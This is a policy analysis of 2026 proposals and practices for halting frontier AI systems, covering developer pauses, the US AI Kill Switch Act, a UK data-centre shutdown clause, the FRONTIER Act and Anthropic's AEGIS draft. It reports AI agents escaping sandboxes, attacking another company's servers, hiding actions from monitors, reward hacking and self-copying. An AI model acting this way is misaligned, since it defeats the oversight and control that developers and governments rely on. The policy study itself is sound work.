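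The classification is also unreliable in places. The two models agreed on what had stopped a system in 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. Corrected for chance, agreement on feasibility was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which both models had agreed and changed five. The split between missing law and missing technology has no agreement figure and depends heavily on a rule that counted deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap. The finding that built-in cutoffs are rare is more reliable, although the database covers only reported incidents and may miss cutoffs that worked without attracting attention.

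### The developers' own pauses

Companies made the largest share of those stops themselves, and OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their own work in 2026. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. The company's safety framework commits it to "halt further development" at that level until it has specified strong enough safeguards. But OpenAI continued developing Astra. As Perez recounts, it suspended only the internal work that did not meet tighter security rules and moved the model into isolated test environments.

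OpenAI went further later that month, pausing frontier training and shifting resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (18 August 2026). The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, on models headed for release. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

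The September pause was wider. On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal inference resumed on 1 October. The only inference OpenAI spoke of resuming was internal, so customers had presumably kept their access throughout.

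During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but this does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit.

Outsiders had little chance to check any of this before training restarted. OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which explains the new defences, on 23 October, three weeks after the restart. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood had meanwhile found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its product safeguards. The Straits Times'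 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, and that OpenAI has now told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

Anthropic disclosed its earlier pauses only afterwards, in a post of 31 August, *Improving Our Alignment and Security Efforts*. In February it had returned Mythos Preview, a model in training, to an earlier version after finding that the model was reward hacking, meaning that it earned high scores without properly doing its tasks. In April Anthropic had frozen the environments it used for reinforcement learning. It also announced in the post that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

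Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in the same month as that first setback. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Semafor reported in February that the company had dropped this commitment and would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. The version in force since 8 July sets out three scenarios for what competitors are doing, and in two of them Anthropic promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed". According to Perez, neither this policy nor the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind provide for halting a model that is already running.

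These pauses show that a developer can stop frontier training for a week or two and start again, but they provide much less evidence about the effects of a long halt. During a short one, engineers can work on security, and training can usually continue from a saved version of the model. The greater risk for a company is falling behind its competitors, which Anthropic's revised policy addresses. An order that stopped one developer for months would expose it fully to that risk, while extending the order to every developer would spread the burden more evenly but require much stronger evidence that all of their models were dangerous.

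Voluntary action has the advantage of speed. By 25 July OpenAI had shut down most of its research model's family and locked away the weights, without waiting for an agency to establish its authority or a court to hear an appeal. But the company chose when to act, how much to shut down and when to restart. In June the same discretion had allowed the hacking test to continue after the alert.

People inside the companies have asked for firmer measures. Days after the Hugging Face disclosure, 1,293 employees of frontier developers called for an international capacity to slow the automated development of AI. In September Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies and agreeing on checkpoints for new capabilities, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. In its August post, Anthropic had asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective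 mechanism for coordinated pacing". The word "lawful" matters because of the antitrust risk that Alaga and Schuett raised. Perez adds that even a successful agreement on pace would not settle who may stop a system that is already running.

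## Emergency shutdown bills in the United States and Britain

OpenAI itself decided when to shut down its agents in July and when to resume training in October. Two legislative proposals from 2026 aimed to let governments order such a shutdown. In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order a company to limit or shut down an AI system. In Britain, an amendment to a cybersecurity bill would have made it possible for a minister to order a data centre to close or to turn off the AI systems running there.

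### Which companies the American bill covers

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (US Congress, 2026) as H.R. 9917 on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The copy on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. This counts against the concern, reported in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* in the libertarian magazine Reason, that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident". The June directive against Anthropic's models more likely prompted the bill. In an op-ed, Lieu called the directive a "blunt trade instrument" that offered nothing between inaction and a worldwide shutdown.

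The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A dollar threshold becomes outdated even faster than one in FLOP. More efficient training lets developers build equally capable systems while staying below either threshold, and when cloud prices fall, they can also use more computation before reaching $100 million.

A company must meet three conditions: it operates the system or a product that incorporates it, it offers the system to others through a hosted service or a programming interface, and it earned at least $500 million from the system, counting affiliates, in the previous calendar year.

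Read literally, the revenue condition would exempt every new model, including the most capable ones, until at least the January after its release. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model earned nothing in 2025 and the bill would not have covered it before January 2027. Homeland Security could fix this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions within 90 days and every year after that. It might, for example, count revenue from a company's whole family of models.

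The bill exempts systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. It probably doesn't cover a company that publishes weights for download and runs no service of its own either, although when officials revise the definitions, they must consider how developers make weights available. Lieu's own concern has been with closed-weight models. He told CNBC in August that advanced ones were already hacking other companies without authorisation (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

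### The ability to shut down

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules. Within 90 days it would have to require each covered company to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop inference
- end users' access
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
- shut the system down

The list does not mention training. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have explicitly required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", including stopping training, before they began training a covered model. It also had no revenue condition, so it would have applied to a model that had never earned anything. The shutdown duty covered only models and derivatives under the developer's control, so it would not have applied to escaped copies.

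H.R. 9917 also describes a graduated response, in which a company might slow the system's answers, restrict users or computing power, disable one capability, or suspend the system before shutting it down. It might also move customers' operations to a backup or an earlier version. Lieu found this kind of graduated response missing in June. The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), claims that the bill would "authorize and establish" such a framework. The bill's text only tells the department to consider requiring one, so rules that required a simple on-off switch could still satisfy it.

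Developers already have most of this ability for models that run only on servers they control. Anthropic took two models offline in an evening, though no statute required it to have that ability. OpenAI took nine days to shut down its internal research model because staff overlooked a saved version. The bill does not require developers to keep an inventory of versions or hold regular drills. CISA would publish shutdown standards, but they would be voluntary and could arrive three months after the mandatory rules.

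Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that such a law could create "a sort of false baseline of safety", which companies would meet and then stop improving on. The criticism is fair, because the leading developers can mostly meet the law's minimum already. Another clause lowers that minimum further by excusing a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company could argue that the failure of its shutdown mechanism in an emergency was such a defect.

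### What would justify an order

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that one of four kinds of "covered incident" has occurred.

| Covered incident | How far it reaches |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down | No harm is necessary. The text does not say who interferes, so an employee could set it off as well as a model |
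| Unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage | The harm must already have happened |
| Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | No harm is necessary |
| Loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend | No harm is necessary |

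The bill gives four examples of loss of control. A system might disobey instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, change its own safety restrictions, subvert a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or gain access to its own weights without authorisation.

The bill comes closest to covering self-replication in its provision on unauthorised access to model weights. This provision would allow an order before the model had copied anything, earlier than Russell's proposal to remove self-replicating systems from the market would. But it does not fit an agent built on an open-weight model, whose weights are already public, so an official would have to argue that the agent's copying of itself was an unintended goal.

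None of the four counts if it happens during red-teaming (adversarial testing in a controlled environment) or "other structured testing". There is good reason for this exclusion, since companies might stop looking for dangerous behaviour if finding it could lead to a shutdown. But it also rules out much of the available evidence. In the press release, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute supports the bill by citing controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Under the bill, no such test could justify an order. In Alaga and Schuett's scheme for coordinated pausing, by contrast, a failed test starts the pause.

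The bill allows an order only after an incident has occurred. Another supporter, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, overstates the power by saying that the government could act when a deployed system poses "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill mentions credible risk only when it describes the graduated measures that companies might have to be able to take.

Yet the Secretary could issue an order over a minor incident, such as an agent hiding a failed step in a coding task from its monitor, which would count as concealing an action. The main safeguard is that any action the Secretary orders must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. Thierer thinks officials are more likely to misuse the power than to stop an emergency with it. His best argument is that three of the four triggers require no harm, so an official hostile to a company would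 have many incidents to choose from.

### From the report to the appeal

A company must report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. If the Secretary issues an order, the company must carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. Preserving the weights keeps the evidence and allows the model to be restored later, but a thief or the model itself could still copy them.

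Anadolu, the Turkish news agency, points out that the bill gives Homeland Security no direct access to a developer's servers. The company would control the "kill switch". CISA would then have to verify compliance through audits, operating data, site inspections or other forensic work. This would improve on OpenAI's voluntary pause, after which training restarted before outsiders had checked the fixes. CISA would also need specialists to do this work. A Republican congressman proposed a pilot programme in November to recruit AI experts to the agency, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

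The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, after which an unanswered request counts as refused. The company may also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no safety standard for bringing the model back, so the company would have to negotiate one, as Anthropic did in June. The Secretary must explain the order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline. It also exempts companies' confidential submissions from freedom-of-information laws.

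### How much the fines would hurt

A company that broke the general rules could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day. Both maximums exceed the average daily revenue that a company at the $500 million revenue threshold would earn from the system, which is about $1.37 million.

A company with annual revenue of $7.3 billion takes in $20 million a day, the same as the higher daily fine. A company with $36.5 billion takes in $100 million a day, so it could defy an order, pay the maximum fine and still keep four-fifths of its revenue. Relative to revenue, the penalty is therefore heaviest for the smallest covered companies, although the largest may run the most capable models. A fine set as a share of revenue would avoid this.

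The Secretary also could not impose the fine during the emergency without first giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing, so it would come too late. The more useful provision against a defiant developer is probably the one that lets the Attorney General ask a federal court for "appropriate relief", which could include an injunction.

### The two incidents the sponsors cite

The sponsors claim in their press release that the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face intrusion and the June shutdown of Anthropic's models, but the bill's text makes both claims doubtful.

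OpenAI said that the intrusion "occurred during an internal evaluation", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill's exclusion for testing therefore seems to cover it. One could argue that the test ended when the agents got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment and OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's servers. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI was still running its evaluation while the agents attacked.

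According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a second obstacle is that the bill covers systems offered to third parties. The research prototype behind most of the intrusion was never offered to them. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but GPT-5.6 was released only in 2026, so it had no revenue from the year before.

On 5 July OpenAI's staff discovered that agents had taken control of a shared internal service. Even if neither obstacle had existed and this had been a covered incident, the company's report would not have been due until 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. Thierer told Reason it was "very unlikely" that the government could use such a bill immediately against a cyber intrusion, and these dates support his view. An order might still have sped up the nine-day shutdown that followed, and CISA would have had to check that the shutdown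 was complete.

Thierer also doubts that the system went rogue, because it did what someone directed it to do. This is less convincing, because few people would say that OpenAI intended what happened. It told its agents to hack within a test, but they attacked another company, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

The Anthropic case fits the bill's conditions even less well. Officials feared that users would get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. No deaths or large losses had occurred, and a model that carries out a user's harmful request is not clearly pursuing a goal of its own. Fable 5 also had no revenue from the previous year. The bill would have given Homeland Security no clear power to act in June, even though Lieu cites that episode as proof that the power is needed. Dropping the revenue condition for new models and allowing orders on strong evidence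 of danger would close much of this gap, but would also give officials more discretion.

### The bill's prospects

H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wants a vote before this Congress ends on 3 January. If the bill doesn't pass by then, it will have to be reintroduced in the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Rival drafts would give shutdown powers to the Commerce Department.

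The committee's current Republican leaders have promoted milder measures. One of the four bills they announced in November would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. According to ExecutiveGov, the board would have no power to regulate, and its findings would not make anyone liable.

The sponsors cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. As they describe it, the question was about requiring companies to have that capability, which is less contentious than letting a cabinet secretary order a shutdown. The article in Reason compares the bill to an "internet kill switch" proposed in 2010, which failed partly because people feared that a government in control of the network might restrict speech.

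Supporters and critics also disagree about competition. Thierer warns that domestic developers could fall behind because American law does not govern Chinese systems. He believes American drone makers fell behind under strict safety rules. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who supports the bill, thinks developers who can monitor and stop their agents will release products faster and win customers. Neither offers much evidence about AI. Maintaining a switch should cost a large developer little, but the developer could lose customers during a long shutdown. In June, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 stayed available while Fable 5 was offline.

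### The British amendment

In June, Labour MP Alex Sobel told the House of Commons that Britain had "no big red button" for shutting down a dangerous data centre, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). He had proposed a new clause 12 for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules on protecting essential services from cyberattack. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists eleven other sponsors, from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, along with one independent. ControlAI, whose plan for a national regulator also included shutdown powers, campaigned for the clause.

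The clause would have allowed, but not required, the government to make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems "used or deployed" by one. Without those regulations, the Secretary of State would not have gained the powers.

To use the powers, the minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that a security or operational failure has affected an important network or information system, that an AI system caused or contributed to the failure, and that the failure poses a "catastrophic risk". This means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister could therefore act before the worst harm occurred, whereas the economic-damage trigger in the American bill requires $100 million of losses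 first.

The clause requires an existing failure and covers only AI systems available to essential services or to a substantial number of people in Britain, so a secret training run would meet neither condition. Sobel described a broader power to MPs, one that would cover the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres and apply where there was enough evidence that things *would* go wrong. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says that the clause could be the first law to define superintelligence. The definition does not affect when a minister may act, because it appears only in a duty to report to Parliament every six months on possible causes of emergencies.

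The British clause is more practical about preparation than the American bill, H.R. 9917. Data centres used to train, deploy or operate AI would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order, set up secure communication channels with the minister, and hold regular emergency exercises. Before reopening, an operator would have to report on the incident and take measures to prevent another. The American bill requires no exercises and sets no conditions for restarting.

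Failing to make these preparations would be a criminal offence. If the minister reasonably believed that someone was committing or about to commit it, regulations could allow officials to close the premises or switch off systems. The operator could then ask the High Court to confirm, change or cancel the requirements, or to order compensation. Oddly, the clause ties the offence and the High Court application to the rules on preparation, but does not expressly extend them to the shutdown direction. For the direction, it requires only a report to Parliament within seven days and a debate. An operator could presumably still seek ordinary judicial review. The regulations would need to set out the consequences of refusing to shut down.

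The Commons considered the clause on 16 June with many other amendments. Sobel spoke about Britain's data centres and the value of being able to regulate them, according to the official record in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* reports that the government had not endorsed his proposal. MPs rejected another new clause, on Britain's dependence on foreign technology, by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

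Sobel's clause evidently did not become part of the Bill at that stage, because the question came up again in the House of Lords. In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed an amendment granting similar powers, including the power to shut down data centres. He called it a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

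### Ordering a company or closing a building

The American bill directs its shutdown order to the company that runs the model, while the British clause directs it to the operator of the building where the model runs. Both approaches have advantages, and they fail in different circumstances.

An order to a developer can work quickly and reach every customer at once, as the June directive did. But the government has to know which developer to contact, and the developer has to cooperate. During the Hugging Face intrusion, nobody outside OpenAI could have identified the company responsible.

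A government can order a data centre to shut down without knowing who developed the AI model or getting the developer's consent. If investigators trace an attack to a particular data centre, the operator can cut the power. But many AI services run in several data centres, and when one closes, the provider can send users' requests to another, perhaps in a different country. Closing one data centre stops a model only if it runs nowhere else or cannot be moved in time.

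Closing a building also cuts off its other customers. Clause 12 would let the minister switch off only the AI systems, which is better, but an operator that rents out machines may not know which of them are running the model, and may have to cut power to the whole site. That might disrupt public services. Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat, told the Commons that about 55% of central government organisations had over 60% of their computing in the cloud, most of it with two American providers.

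In the same debate, Collins put the damage from the 2025 cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover at £1.6–2.1 billion, including losses to its suppliers. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, said an attack on Marks & Spencer had stopped online sales for months and cut half-year profits from £390 million to £3 million. These figures show how expensive it is for a single company to lose its systems, and a large data centre may serve many companies. They are not forecasts for an ordered shutdown, which might last only hours and would end when the government chose.

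Switching off a model also causes harm, even when the data centre stays open. In June, businesses could fall back on an older Claude model, but organisations using Mythos 5 to find and repair security flaws lost it for two weeks, while attackers could still use other companies' models. The more that hospitals, banks or power companies rely on one model, the more dangerous a sudden shutdown becomes, and the more they need a tested replacement. H.R. 9917 would require officials to consider backups and the risk to critical infrastructure when they write the rules. Clause 12 has no equivalent requirement. It does not expressly require a shutdown to be proportionate, and it gives a data centre's other customers no right to compensation.

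A building order would be most useful against a training run, which needs a large cluster of chips in one place and has no users to cut off. But clause 12 covers only systems already available to the public or to essential services, so it excludes models still in training.

British ministers also have no power over data centres abroad, so a model running on American servers could continue to serve British users even after every AI data centre in Britain had closed. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) includes government amendments, proposed in the Lords, that would let ministers order designated organisations, such as providers of essential services, to stop using a supplier's goods or services when they pose a risk to national security. The power would cover foreign suppliers and risks that have not yet materialised, but any requirement must be necessary and proportionate.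 The text is not specific to AI, but it appears wide enough for a minister to tell a power company to stop using a particular model, while the model would keep running for everyone else.

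## Two drafts for a Commerce Department power: the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's AEGIS Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would not let Homeland Security act on a test result, because it excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Two other American proposals from 2026 rely on outside evaluators to find the danger first. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model by order, while the AEGIS Act, which Anthropic drafted and showed privately to congressional offices, would require the department to persuade a federal judge.

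### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July, the same day as the Kill Switch Act. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, one sponsor, Erin Houchin of Indiana, cited that week's news of an AI system breaking out of its developer's testing environment. The bill is the safety part of the Great American AI Act, a much longer discussion draft that Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published in June.

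The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer, and larger developers have more duties.

| Tier | Size over the past 36 months, with affiliates | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new or substantially changed model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
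| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a risk framework; register; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed evaluator to assess risks continuously, including risks from internal use |

The upper tiers require both revenue and spending, so a company that had spent $20 billion on a model and sold nothing would face no audit. But the emergency power applies to every frontier developer, so the Secretary could halt a model that had earned no revenue. The Kill Switch Act's revenue condition would prevent such a halt.

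Commerce officials may raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so they could not respond as more efficient training brought equally capable models below it. The sponsors presumably wanted to reassure small companies that the law would never expand to cover them.

### The licensed evaluators

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the evaluators, which the bill calls independent verification organizations. Applicants must show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of their testing methods. Evaluators have a strong reason to report problems, because they can lose their licence if a model they verified turns out to be poorly safeguarded, unless they had reported the problem and the developer failed to fix it.

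Evaluators would report to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If new information overturned an earlier finding, they would have seven days to report it. They would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is lenient for very useful models, since large benefits can offset a large risk.

An evaluator that finds a model failing this standard in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. But the first mandatory assessments could be more than a year away, because the department has 180 days to write the licensing rules and developers then have up to a year from the first suitable licence to retain an evaluator. The emergency power would start at once and does not depend on a referral, so a Secretary who used it before those assessments began might have to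 rely on government testers or the developer's own reports.

### What the Secretary could suspend

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve at least one of the following:

- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
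- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- the model evading the control of its developer or user

The bill defines "imminent" loosely. An imminent catastrophic risk is a "present or impending catastrophic risk", so a risk can qualify even if the disaster itself is months away. A court could read the word more strictly, but as written the bill allows an order as soon as a material risk exists.

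The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use, wholly or in part. An order might apply only to certain users, purposes or means of access, or only while a particular safeguard is missing. With this power, the Secretary could have barred unvetted users from Fable 5 in June while leaving Mythos 5 available to its known partners.

The order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. In July OpenAI overlooked a saved version of its research model for days, and an order under this bill would have covered that version automatically. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. It would not bind someone unconnected to the developer who had already downloaded the weights.

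The process has two stages, starting with a provisional order. The Secretary needs only a preliminary determination to issue one, but must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary states in writing that the danger leaves no time. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lapses after at most 45 days. The Secretary cannot issue another on the same facts.

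The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. A developer that asks on the last day would have its answer by day 40, leaving the Secretary five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expires. A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days. The Secretary may renew it without limit, but must make new findings each time.

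Every order must state the criteria for ending it, which neither Lutnick's letter in June nor the Kill Switch Act did. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets those criteria or the imminent risk has passed. The developer can apply to have the order lifted at any time and must receive an answer within 14 days.

Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, half the Kill Switch Act's maximum, and anyone who wilfully violated one could also go to prison for up to ten years. Prison is probably the better deterrent for a company with tens of billions in revenue, because an executive cannot treat it as a business expense.

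### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating a bill, after Politico obtained the draft, dated 29 September. The bill grew out of the company's June *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), which named four risks: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft's halt power covers risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model evading its developer's controls. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and the harm threshold is the same as in the FRONTIER Act.

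Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours after completing its assessment to notify the department. Commerce could then ask the federal district court in Washington to suspend the model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that under the draft, no other federal agency or official could halt a model's development, deployment or internal use. The draft also bans destroying a model, so a suspended one could return to service.

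The June framework had left more options open, and the draft took one of the most restrictive of those for emergencies. The framework presented court enforcement as one option, alongside an agency that could impose remedies directly. For emergencies, it suggested that a provisional halt could take effect before court review and end after a set period unless a court upheld it. It would also have let the agency act when a developer had skipped a required evaluation, or when an evaluator found a "significant risk" of catastrophe, even if the risk was not imminent.

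The draft goes further than the framework by allowing a court to halt a developer's internal use of a dangerous model as well as its release, and by requiring developers to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, presented both provisions as responses to the summer's incidents. His statement appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

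### A self-copying model under each draft

Suppose an evaluator tests a new model two weeks before its planned release and finds that it copies itself to rented servers in most trials, but no one has been harmed.

The test could count as evidence under the FRONTIER Act, because the emergency power has no exclusion for testing. A model that sets up copies without permission is plausibly "evading control" of its developer, and "present" is easy to satisfy if the risk already exists. "Materially contribute" is harder to satisfy, because copies on rented servers injure nobody by themselves. The Secretary would have to explain how they could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

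The Secretary could easily justify an order if the self-copying model was also an expert hacker, because copies that no one could switch off could attack hospitals or power grids. The Secretary would struggle to justify one for a model that was good at copying itself but otherwise mediocre. The order against the hacking model could be narrow. It might forbid release and any internal use with network access, let training continue on isolated machines, and end once the developer had shown that the copying had stopped.

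AEGIS has the same harm threshold and also covers models that evade control, so Commerce would need the same evidence about hacking. It would then have to show that the danger was imminent. The developer's lawyers could reply that the release was two weeks away and that any disaster would come even later.

Even if the judge rejected that argument, the department would face another obstacle. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, reads the draft as requiring Commerce to show that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe. Before a release, an alternative nearly always exists, such as a delay or a ban on network access, and the developer could offer one. The judge would then probably refuse the halt. Little would be lost if the developer kept its word, but the public would be relying on a voluntary pause.

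### Agency order or court order

A court can act quickly. Mowshowitz points out that under American workplace-safety law, the government already goes to a district court over imminent dangers, and a judge can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. An AEGIS petition with an evaluator's report attached might succeed within a day or so. By comparison, Anthropic took nearly five hours to withdraw Fable 5 after it received the June letter. The burden of proof would delay a halt far more than the court process, because before filing, officials would have to gather evidence that alternatives had failed.

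Calvin objects mainly to this burden. As he describes it in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the court would give the department's reasoning no deference and would have to consider the harm a halt does to the developer. The draft does not also tell the court to consider the harm of not halting. Calvin thinks the bill would leave people less protected than existing law does. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, called the draft "astonishingly bad".

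Cimino replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, so courts should apply a meaningful standard. He also conceded that the standard must not be so high that nobody uses the power, and said Anthropic would keep discussing the wording. Mowshowitz objects that workplace dangers are a poor comparison, because a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo. This is the best argument for letting an official act first. A wrongful halt of a few days costs a company revenue and disrupts its customers, while a wrongful refusal to halt a model could lead to the release of copies that nobody can recall.

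But that argument supports only a short halt without a judge, and the FRONTIER Act allows a long one. Apart from constitutional claims, no court may review a provisional order until a final order replaces it, so if the Secretary let the order lapse on day 45, a court might never rule on it. The Secretary runs the hearing, or picks the officer who does, and has to show only "adequate evidence". Even a final order stands unless the court finds it arbitrary or unlawful.

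Anthropic has particular reason to worry about this. Lutnick took its models offline in June, and a federal judge later found the Pentagon's separate measures against the company illegal and baseless. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thinks AEGIS is weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but he allows that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit the emergency power if they did not trust the executive branch to use it responsibly. According to Lau and colleagues, House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions, but the inquiry has reached no finding.

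The FRONTIER Act contains one strong protection against a repeat of June. Its emergency order would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A court could throw out an export letter sent for that reason. Officials could easily avoid this protection, however, by giving a different reason or, as in June, none. The AEGIS draft's bar on other agencies looks broader, but Cimino said it would not replace export controls or the government's other national security authorities. If he is right, Anthropic's bill would still allow the kind of export restriction that Lutnick used against the company.

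The provisional remedy in Anthropic's June framework seems better than either bill. An agency could halt a model immediately, which would be fast enough for an emergency, and the halt would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. The framework doesn't specify how long that period is, but if it were short, an independent decision-maker would review the halt well before day 45.

A judge would also depend heavily on the evaluator, who may be the only outsider with a close view of the model. Bullock objects that AEGIS would not license evaluators, and he expects them to compete for developers' business by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would also choose their evaluators, but an evaluator could lose its licence for being too lenient. Anthropic had itself warned of "evaluator shopping" in its framework and suggested assigning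 highly rated evaluators at random. Cimino said the company was still considering its options.

### The harm threshold and the choice of target

Both drafts take the figures of 50 people and $1 billion from existing law. California's SB 53 requires developers to explain how they manage risks of that size, according to a California Assembly analysis. The law firm Akerman describes a very similar definition in Illinois's SB 315, which it expects to cover perhaps a dozen companies. In those laws the threshold determines what a company must disclose, and setting it high mainly reduces paperwork. If officials must meet the same threshold before they can stop a model, they may have to wait for proof of a disaster.

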